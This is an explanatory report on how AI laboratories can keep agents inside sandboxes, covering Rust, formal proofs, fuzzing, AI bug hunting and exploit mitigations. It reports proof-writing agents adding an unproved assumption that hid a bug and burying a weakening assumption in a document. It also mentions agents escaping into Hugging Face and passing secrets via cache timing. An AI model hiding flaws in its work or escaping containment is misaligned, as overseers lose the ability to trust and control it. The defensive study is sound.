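Every memory access here is valid, so a release build would report no error. A debug build would have stopped only if a tester had tried numbers this large. In unsafe code there may be no bounds check either, and a wrapped number can then do as much damage as in C.

### Android's record

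Older estimates of the share of serious vulnerabilities caused by memory bugs no longer apply to Android. For years, the usual estimate for large C and C++ programs was about 70%. Older documentation from the Android Open Source Project gives a similar figure, over 60% of Android's high-severity flaws.

Memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, according to *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. A chart in *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), a post by a member of Google's Android team, shows that the share exceeded 70% from 2019 to 2021 and has been lower every year since. In 2025, the chart's latest year, it dropped below 20% for the first time. The number of memory bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

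Google introduced Rust to Android mostly through new code, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2022) reported that about 21% of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust, including parts that handle cryptographic keys and virtual machines. Android then had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, and nobody had found a memory vulnerability in them. By 2025 it had roughly 5 million, and Google's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

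The policy works because people gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, while new code adds new ones. Google also replaces old code where the danger is greatest. In Chromium, it now uses Rust instead of C++ to read PNG images, web fonts and JSON data.

These averages understate the risk of leaving old code unchanged in an isolation boundary. VENOM and PwnEscape both came from code more than ten years old. Old code may have few bugs per line, but an agent that can read all of it needs only one or two to escape.

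### How fair the comparison is

Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++. Google's historical figure for C and C++ in Android is about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. In 5 million lines of Rust, it had found one, or 0.2 per million. Google calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction, though its figures imply a 5,000-fold reduction.

A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, but chance alone can't explain a gap this wide. If Rust's true rate were one bug per million lines, Google would have expected to find about five, with only about a 4% chance of finding one or none. Even that rate would be 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

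A bigger problem is that the figures include only known bugs, and researchers and attackers have had much longer to search Android's C and C++ than its Rust. But if Rust had 50 undiscovered bugs for the one that Google found, its rate would still be about 100 times lower. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rust because its code is newer, and new code normally has more bugs left in it.

The two bodies of code may also do different jobs. When Google measured how long reviews took and how often it withdrew changes, it compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers. Vander Stoep does not describe any such matching for the vulnerability rates.

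The falling share is weaker evidence for Rust than the rates are. It covers code in Java and Kotlin, two other memory-safe languages, as well as Rust, and better testing of the old C++ may have contributed. The share also depends on how many other flaws people find, and safe languages do little to prevent those. If the reported numbers and percentages count the same flaws, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and could have had as many as 158 in 2024.

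These problems could shrink the difference considerably, but it is hard to see how they could explain all of it.

### Two bugs in unsafe Rust

Google's one bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads AVIF images. Google caught it in 2025 before any public release, but still gave it a number, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get priority. Android's memory manager, Scudo, would have prevented an attack anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible guard pages, and an overflow that reaches one crashes the program. Mitigations such as guard pages and memory tagging protect unsafe Rust as well as C.

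About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as dangerous as C, Google would have expected about 200 memory vulnerabilities in them. It found only one. Vander Stoep suggests this is partly because most of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe code, programmers keep unsafe code in small sections that they can reason about separately, and reviewers look at it more carefully.

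The Linux kernel's Rust code received its first CVE number in December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, which carries messages between programs on Android. One thread could remove a record from a list through an unsafe operation. The programmer had written in a comment that this was safe because the record was always either in its owner's list or in no list. But a clean-up function moved the records to a temporary list and released the lock that kept other threads away. Another thread could then change the temporary list while the clean-up function was still using it, which corrupted the list's pointers.

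The compiler could not check the condition in the comment, and the condition was false. The out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747, is similar if it came from settings that the guest could change after Firecracker had checked them.

OSV's record scores the Binder flaw 7.8 out of 10, with the highest ratings for data theft and alteration. But gregkh (2025), a kernel maintainer, wrote that it "just causes a crash", and that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVE numbers the same day. Linux has far more C than Rust, so the comparison between the two languages is less impressive than it sounds.

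### What seL4's proof covers

A proof can give C code the guarantees that Rust's compiler provides, and others that no compiler provides. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the jobs that require full privileges and leaves files, networks and most drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always follow a written specification. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of an argument supplied by people.

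The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract gives the effect of each system call, the middle one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the last is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what the middle description allows, and that the middle description allows only what the abstract one allows. The model puts no limits on how programs running on the kernel behave, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

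Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, facts that are true before and after every system call. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type, which rules out use-after-free and type confusion.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes that could still crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

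Changes also took a lot of effort. A simple new system call took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and a more realistic memory system took at least a year and a half of proof work.

seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes later extensions. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, proofs now reach the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also show that a properly configured kernel keeps programs from altering or reading each other's data. For 64-bit Arm and x86, the processors in most servers, the proofs stop at the C code, and the version for several processor cores is still unproved.

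seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other assumptions. On Arm, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. They also assume that the hardware works correctly, and that devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards and GPUs, either are absent or behave as intended. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing.

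seL4 can run Linux in a virtual machine, with the monitor as an ordinary unprivileged program. If an agent used a bug like VENOM to take over that monitor, it would face a verified kernel instead of Linux. The monitor itself would still need its own proof or a safe language.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has applied this kind of proof to a commercial cloud. Its Nitro hypervisor separates the virtual machines that customers rent through EC2. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that Amazon moved the code that enforces this separation into a small Rust component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each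 one. A flaw in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore not be enough to expose one customer's data to another.

The engine became generally available in June 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor (InfoQ, 2026). Its model and proofs come to 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 announced in December 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

Amazon's engineers used only a simple subset of Rust whose meaning they could define exactly in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that the code follows its specification, never stops with an error, never violates memory safety, and keeps each guest's data private and unaltered.

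The proof must also rule out integer overflow. Before the code can add x and y, the engineers must show that the sum always fits. Suppose both are unsigned 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255. If earlier code guarantees that neither exceeds 100, the sum is at most 200 and the proof succeeds. If y could be 200, the sum could reach 300, and the proof would fail until someone added a check or used a wider type. A debug build would detect the overflow only if a test used numbers whose sum exceeded 255.

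To prove that secrets stay private, the engineers compare two states of the system that contain different secrets but look identical to an observer. They show that the two states still look identical after each step, apart from information that the design allows out, so the observer learns nothing else about the secret.

According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026), the proof covers the engine's code for creating, running and managing virtual machines, but only some of its code for handling a guest's memory faults. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices or the emulated interrupt controller. Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware.

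Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but Columbia Engineering made much the same claim in 2021 about SeKVM, a research system. Amazon Science claims only that Nitro is the first such hypervisor that a commercial cloud has put into use, which is easier to defend. Saidi also wrote that Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would be more useful than either claim about Nitro.

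The engine separates one EC2 machine from another. A company that runs many Firecracker sandboxes on one rented machine relies on Linux and KVM to keep them apart, so the engine would not have stopped PwnEscape from exposing the host's memory.

### Proofs written by AI agents

The main argument against proof has been its cost, which AI has already changed. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that language models had failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of corrections. By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had used Claude Code agents to verify an entire kernel in 102 days, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*.

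The kernel was xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about three-quarters as many as the original seL4, but its proof also covers several processor cores, the start-up code and the compiled program. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. That length is less of a drawback than it once would have been, because agents wrote every line that other tools didn't generate, and a proof checker verifies the proof so that no person has to read it.

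Maintaining the proofs also became easier. Any change to xv6 altered the compiled program and broke proofs throughout the project, and an agent repaired them within several hours.

The work uncovered 11 bugs, ten in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One of the 11 was an integer overflow. If a user made enough links to a file, the count wrapped round to a negative number, and the kernel crashed when someone removed a link. The count would have wrapped in the same way in a Rust release build. Another bug could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

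Part of the result is very close to what an AI laboratory needs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to xv6 and proved that any program inside it, however hostile, leaves the kernel intact and can change files only through those already open to it. But they did not prove that one program can't read another's secrets. A sandboxed program can also still write to the screen, so it could fool the user with a fake command prompt.

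People still had to do the hardest thinking, because the agents were poor at choosing useful abstractions and at reasoning about several processors at once. Some agents spent days adding detail without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions totaled about three times the length of their paper.

The agents also made mistakes that a proof checker can't catch. One altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Another proved that files survive a crash, but its theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk each time. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to judge whether the theorem is worth having. For xv6's main theorem,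 that requires understanding 4,627 lines of definitions and a much longer model of the processor.

Extending this to Linux would be far harder, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and nobody has written a specification for most of them. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a more realistic model, because Amazon kept the part that needed proving small.

It is less clear how much AI reduces the work of rewriting C in Rust. The xv6 kernel stayed in C, so the closest evidence is that an agent later translated the whole proof into Lean, another proof language, with much less supervision than the original had needed. There, the checker rejected any proof that didn't work. A Rust compiler would reject most memory errors in a translated program, but it would accept a translation that changed the program's behavior. Agents may therefore be able to rewrite code with little effort before anyone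 can easily confirm that the new version is right, unless the old one has very good tests or a specification.

### Logic flaws and hardware

A proof can exclude some logic flaws that Rust allows. Copy Fail let users change files they were only allowed to read. If the kernel's specification had forbidden this, nobody could have completed a proof for the faulty code. Writing a specification can itself help reveal flaws. In xv6, a request to end process number 0 marked an unused process slot, so a later program died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed how odd it was when they tried to specify it.

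The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A perfect proof of OpenAI's hypervisor would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents had permission to use the package service. seL4's developers likewise say of their own kernel that "any system, no matter how secure, can be used in insecure ways."

Every proof about software relies on a description of the processor, which may be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of RISC-V. The bug let one processor core restore access to a page of memory after another core had withdrawn it. They tested their version of the model against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, but such tests can cover only some of a chip's behavior.

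These models also leave out some behavior of real chips, such as the bit flips in GPU memory and the cache timing that let OpenAI's agents pass secrets between virtual machines. A laboratory should therefore keep any secret that an agent must not learn on a separate physical machine from the agent.

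## Finding the bugs first: fuzzing and AI bug hunting

Linux and QEMU will remain mostly C for years, and neither will be proved correct soon, so their maintainers also have to find bugs one at a time, preferably before attackers do. For a long time the most productive automated method was fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. In 2026 AI models began to find bugs that fuzzers had missed for years, and maintainers struggled to keep up with the reports.

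### How fuzzing works

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they keep track of which parts of a program have run and use this to choose their next inputs. A fuzzer might test a video decoder like this:

1. It starts with a few ordinary video files.
2. It picks one and changes it at random, perhaps by flipping some bits, deleting a piece or replacing a number with a very large one.
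3. It runs the decoder on the changed file. The compiler has added code that records each branch the decoder takes.
4. If the file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it discards the file.
5. If the decoder crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for a developer to examine.

The fuzzer then goes back to the second step, often thousands of times a second.

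Keeping the files that reach new code greatly reduces the number of files a fuzzer has to try. Suppose the decoder checks a file's first four bytes one at a time and rejects the file at the first wrong one. A random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. A coverage-guided fuzzer can try all 256 values of the first byte, detect that one of them takes the decoder to the second check, and keep that file. If it does the same for the other three bytes, it needs at most 1,024 tries in total.

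Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so the fuzzer also needs a way to detect them. A program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer, for example, may hit unused padding and keep running normally. Developers therefore test a version built with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the program. AddressSanitizer, the best known, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and keeps freed blocks out of use for a while. It stops the program at the first access to either. The checks roughly halve the program's speed, so developers usually leave them out of the version they release.

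AddressSanitizer detects bad memory accesses but not bad arithmetic. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, a 32-bit total wraps round on messages longer than four gigabytes. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its models says this lets an attacker forge a message's authentication code. Anthropic classes the flaw as weak cryptography, so AddressSanitizer probably would not have detected it, even if a fuzzer had tested such a long message. Other sanitizers can detect arithmetic overflow, but C allows unsigned numbers to wrap, and programs sometimes do this on purpose.

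### Kernels and hypervisors are harder to fuzz

A file decoder suits fuzzing well. It takes one input, starts afresh each time, and loses only its own process when it crashes.

A kernel takes a sequence of system calls, and later calls often depend on earlier ones. For example, a program must open a file before it can use the number the kernel assigns to it. Random calls would mostly fail at the first check, so Syzkaller works from written descriptions of what each call expects. The kernel also keeps its state between calls, and some bugs appear only when two processors do things in a particular order, so a developer may not be able to reproduce a crash. Fuzzers usually run the kernel in a virtual machine and restart it after a crash, which is slow.

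Hypervisors receive input through many channels, including device registers and queues in memory that the guest can change at any moment. The order of events also matters. The out-of-bounds write in Firecracker required a guest to change a device's settings after activating the device. A fuzzer that only sent bad settings to a new device each time would have had little chance of finding the bug. Outsiders also lack the source code for closed products such as ESXi, which makes it much harder to add sanitizers and coverage recording.

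Browser sandboxes have a similar problem. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls sandbox escapes "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing". To find one, a tester has to imitate a compromised page process rather than supply an ordinary web page.

### A marker that was also a number

Fuzzers can also miss bugs in file decoders. Researchers have written papers about fuzzing libraries like FFmpeg, which nearly every large video service uses. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

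H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table that stores each block's slice number as a 16-bit value, from 0 to 65,535. The decoder first fills the table with 65,535 to mark every position as not yet assigned to a slice. It counts the slices with a 32-bit number and sets no limit on the count.

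Ordinary video has a handful of slices in each frame. If a frame has 65,536, the last is number 65,535, which the decoder also uses to mark empty positions. The decoder can then mistake an empty position for a neighbour in the same slice, write outside its buffer and crash. The mistake was to give one value two meanings. No number overflows here, because 65,535 fits in 16 bits. A decoder written in Rust could have had the same confusion, but a bounds check would have stopped the write.

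The marker dates from 2003, but it became dangerous in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the buffer, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Coverage probably did not help fuzzers find this bug. A frame with 50,000 slices takes much the same branches as a frame with five, so a fuzzer guided by coverage is unlikely to keep the larger file and build on it. Fuzzers also tend to favor small files, which run faster. A model that reads the code can identify that a 32-bit count goes into a 16-bit table whose top value is special, then make one file to test the idea. Mozilla reports a similar bug in Firefox, where an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number. Fuzzers had also missed that bug for years.

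Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a project's source code in a container and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy usually started from a different file. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old overflow in the handling of network sequence numbers that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the overflow cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

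These searches still depend on fuzzing tools. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* credits Mythos Preview with finding another FFmpeg flaw, an out-of-bounds read that fuzzing triggered in an audio decoder. Mozilla built its AI system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Its earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be useful. A model that can run a test under AddressSanitizer can discard its wrong guesses. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found this way, and all of them were real.

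### What defenders have found

DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help, and the organisers planted realistic flaws in copies of well-known open-source projects. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). The average repair took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%, though on a different set of tasks.

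The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, and the teams used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But most isolation software is written in C, so a good average repair rate across languages may not apply to it. The teams also had to prove most finds with an input that crashed a prepared test program, so the contest was a better test of finding the kinds of bugs that fuzzers look for than of finding bugs in a hypervisor.

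Even programs that are constantly fuzzed still have bugs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes important open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand of these projects. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five grades, a few in the next two, and complete control of the program in ten cases. Its two predecessors each produced between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and only one more serious crash.

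Mozilla's campaign gives the clearest picture of what this means for a single large project. In 2025 it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
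| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mozilla's older methods found less than a tenth of the bugs. The comparison is slightly unfair, because years of fuzzing had already removed the bugs that fuzzers are good at finding. Some of the newly found bugs were old, including one from about 20 years earlier. One of the new finds let a compromised page process send an image for the main browser process to decode, which would be dangerous if the decoder also had a flaw.

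Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to most bugs with symptoms such as a use-after-free, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs than testing whether each one can be exploited. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone has a working exploit. Most of these bugs would also get an attacker only as far as a sandboxed process.

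### The repair backlog

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few open-source projects have that many. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and selected partners use its models to look for flaws in important software. Its dashboard shows how many findings had reached each stage by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
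| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in the original project | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Only 1,862 of the reports had been checked this way, so a large share of the 6,009 confirmed findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Some of these unreported findings were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has held back many real bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

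VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better guide to repairs. VulnCheck's own September article put it at 421, so maintainers patched about 208 flaws in those two months, not 15. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

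Even at the larger figure of 208 repairs in two months, maintainers would need roughly three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, assuming no new reports. This estimate is uncertain because some reports are wrong and many are recent. But Anthropic's models added almost 12,000 candidates in the same two months. Each repair must also get through the patch gap before it protects anyone.

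Checking the reports takes much of the time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours or days to assess, better reports take longer, and few include a fix. Once his team confirms a flaw, the fix is usually quick. A model that wrote patches in 45 minutes would therefore leave most of the work on curl's reports undone.

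The quality of the reports is disputed. Carlini and colleagues had outside experts check the severity of 198 findings, and the experts' ratings exactly matched the model's on 89%. Maintainers have been less impressed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had assessed 34 of 45 recent reports from Anthropic. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. A real bug can be harmless in the way people use the program, and a maintainer can usually judge that better than an outside expert.

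Anthropic has also sent maintainers many unchecked reports at their request. In October it put the number at nearly 5,000. The total on the dashboard was lower by November, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the reports were duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers presumably also spent time identifying these duplicates.

Smaller, carefully checked batches seem to work better. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's own project reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. Smaller batches are also easier to handle, so careful checking may be only part of the reason. Reporting only checked findings also leaves the unchecked ones in place for someone else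 to discover.

### Does the supply of bugs run out?

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued after the April campaign that if a program has a fixed number of bugs, maintainers who keep fixing them will eventually finish. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes him as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If that also holds for later, better models, they will find the remaining bugs faster but won't keep discovering new kinds.

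Statisticians can estimate how many bugs a piece of code has, and so how many remain, by comparing two independent searches of it. Suppose the first search finds 100 bugs and the second finds 60, including 30 that the first also found. The first search found half of the second one's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 200. If the searches had only three bugs in common, the estimate would be 2,000.

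The estimate is too low if the same bugs are easy for both searchers to find, which is probably the case for AI searchers. Stenberg attributes duplicate reports to people running the same tools, and VulnCheck has seen several researchers report the same AI-found flaw. Overlap between similar tools may mean only that those tools have found all the bugs they can. Anthropic defines the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger as repeats among its own findings, although VulnCheck cites them as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first. The duplicates are therefore little evidence of whether independent searchers find the same bugs.

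In November 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had found another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox that nobody had known about. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), the model also found that 30 known bugs were worse than people had thought. OpenAI sent proposed fixes with its Firefox findings and with 304 critical results for the Linux kernel.

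Eighty-one is fewer than the 180 high-severity bugs that Mozilla fixed in one release in April. This might mean that fewer bugs remain, or the two searches may have differed in effort. Some of the flaws may also be in code written after April. The overlap method can't settle this either, because Mozilla fixed the bugs on the first list before the second search.

Other figures from Firefox are no clearer, because a high count of fixes could mean that many bugs remain or that Mozilla is removing them quickly. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) say in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases have included more security fixes. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities* that one round of updates to Chrome and Firefox in late September fixed over 100 flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn that CVE counts are an unreliable measure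 of security, because companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds instead of grouping them.

The main arguments against depletion are that programmers keep adding code and that bugs may be very dense. Fixing ten bugs that let a program escape makes an attacker's search much harder if the kernel has 20 of them, but changes almost nothing if it has 2,000. The Trail of Bits agent found five unknown flaws in fully updated QEMU and libslirp within hours, which suggests that such bugs were fairly dense there. Bugs seem sparser in curl, though it is much smaller than Linux and many people have examined it closely. Reports keep arriving, but Cornelißen notes that five findings Mythos Preview had called confirmed amounted to one minor flaw.

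Running out of bugs to find therefore seems plausible for small, stable programs and unlikely any time soon for Linux, which is another reason to keep a monitor small. Anthropic's public list includes flaws in several parts of the isolation boundary. In Firecracker, the setting a guest could change too late was the size of a queue. Two Linux entries are use-after-free bugs that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. The flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, is a logic flaw in which a misleading link in a container's image could make runc write to the host's files.

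About two-thirds of the flaws with CVE numbers on that list are memory bugs. Carlini and colleagues looked for memory bugs partly because they are easy to confirm, so this share doesn't show that they are the main danger. Attackers have made little use of the new finds so far. VulnCheck knows of two cases of exploitation among the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity said in a podcast from Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing, even though the number of recorded flaws was.

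Maintainers can also block many escapes with one change. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering objects that the main process shared among its scripts. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each escape separately. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this method many times and failed.

Searching for bugs before attackers do helps defenders even if there are always more to find, because they can remove most of the bugs that an attacker with the same tools would find. An AI laboratory may not have this advantage. The model in its sandbox may be stronger than any the maintainers of Linux or QEMU have had access to, so it could find bugs that their searches missed. The laboratory could have each new model search the laboratory's isolation software before giving the model ordinary work, as OpenAI's red team has done with some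 of its models. But the new model also needs a sandbox during that search, before anyone has fixed the bugs it finds.

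## Exploit mitigations tested against AI models

Until somebody fixes those bugs, the laboratory depends partly on mitigations that make them harder to exploit. Several of the most common mitigations are more than 20 years old, and their designers had human attackers in mind. In 2026 researchers began testing them against AI models, using real flaws with the mitigations switched on and off.

### What each defence prevents

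Many exploits depend on knowing where something is in memory. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts, and the Linux kernel can randomise its own addresses at boot. If there were 256 possible positions, an exploit that had to guess would work about once in 256 tries and usually crash the program otherwise. But if another bug let the attacker read an address from the program's memory, the attacker could work out the layout instead of guessing.

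A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places in front of a function's return address, the location where the program continues after the function ends. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary. Before the function returns, the program checks the canary and stops if it has changed.

Memory tagging gives each small block of memory a tag and puts the same tag in the program's addresses for that block. The processor compares the two tags at each access and stops the program if they differ. Arm's version has 16 possible tags. If a program uses an old address after the memory manager has given the block a new random tag, there is therefore about one chance in 16 that the tags match and the processor misses the mistake.

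Control-flow integrity limits where a program can jump. Programs often look up the address of the next code to run from memory, and an attacker may be able to overwrite that address. The compiler lists the legitimate destinations, and the program stops if it is about to jump anywhere else. A shadow stack protects return addresses by keeping a second copy that ordinary code can't change.

The designers of V8's memory sandbox assumed that attackers would manage to corrupt V8's objects, which sit in one region of memory. An object that refers to something outside the region holds only a position in a table where V8 keeps the real address. An attacker who changes the position can choose a different entry but can't supply an address of their own.

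A compiler can also add a trap that stops the program when the result of a calculation doesn't fit in its integer type. Traps would have turned the subtraction in CVE-2022-0185 and the vertex count in Skia into crashes. They would not have helped against VENOM or PwnEscape, neither of which involved an arithmetic overflow. They are also hard to turn on for a whole kernel, because some kernel code deliberately lets values wrap around.

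Randomisation, canaries and tagging lower an attacker's odds, because each relies on a secret or on chance. The other three remove a capability, as safe languages and system-call filters do, so repeating the same attempt doesn't help the attacker. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) recommends control-flow checks and hardware shadow stacks for this reason, since they can "retire whole exploit classes at once". The removal isn't always complete, because control-flow integrity still allows a jump to any destination on its list, and V8's sandbox has bugs of its own. None of the six defences would have stopped Copy Fail, in which the kernel wrote to a place it was allowed to write to.

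### ExploitGym with the defences off and on

The most useful experiment is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It contains 898 real flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. It then has two hours to write a working exploit. To succeed, it must read a secret that it can reach only by running code with forbidden privileges, and an AI judge agent must agree that it used the intended flaw.

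Wang and colleagues can turn four defences on or off: address randomisation everywhere, canaries in ordinary programs, V8's memory sandbox, and the kernel's restriction on creating user namespaces. They did not vary control-flow integrity, memory tagging or overflow traps.

Each model had one attempt at each task with the defences off and its maker's filters on hacking requests disabled. Wang and colleagues then turned the defences on and repeated only the tasks that the model had solved. In this table, the number before each arrow is the successes with the defences off, and the number after it is how many remained with them on:

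| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
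| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

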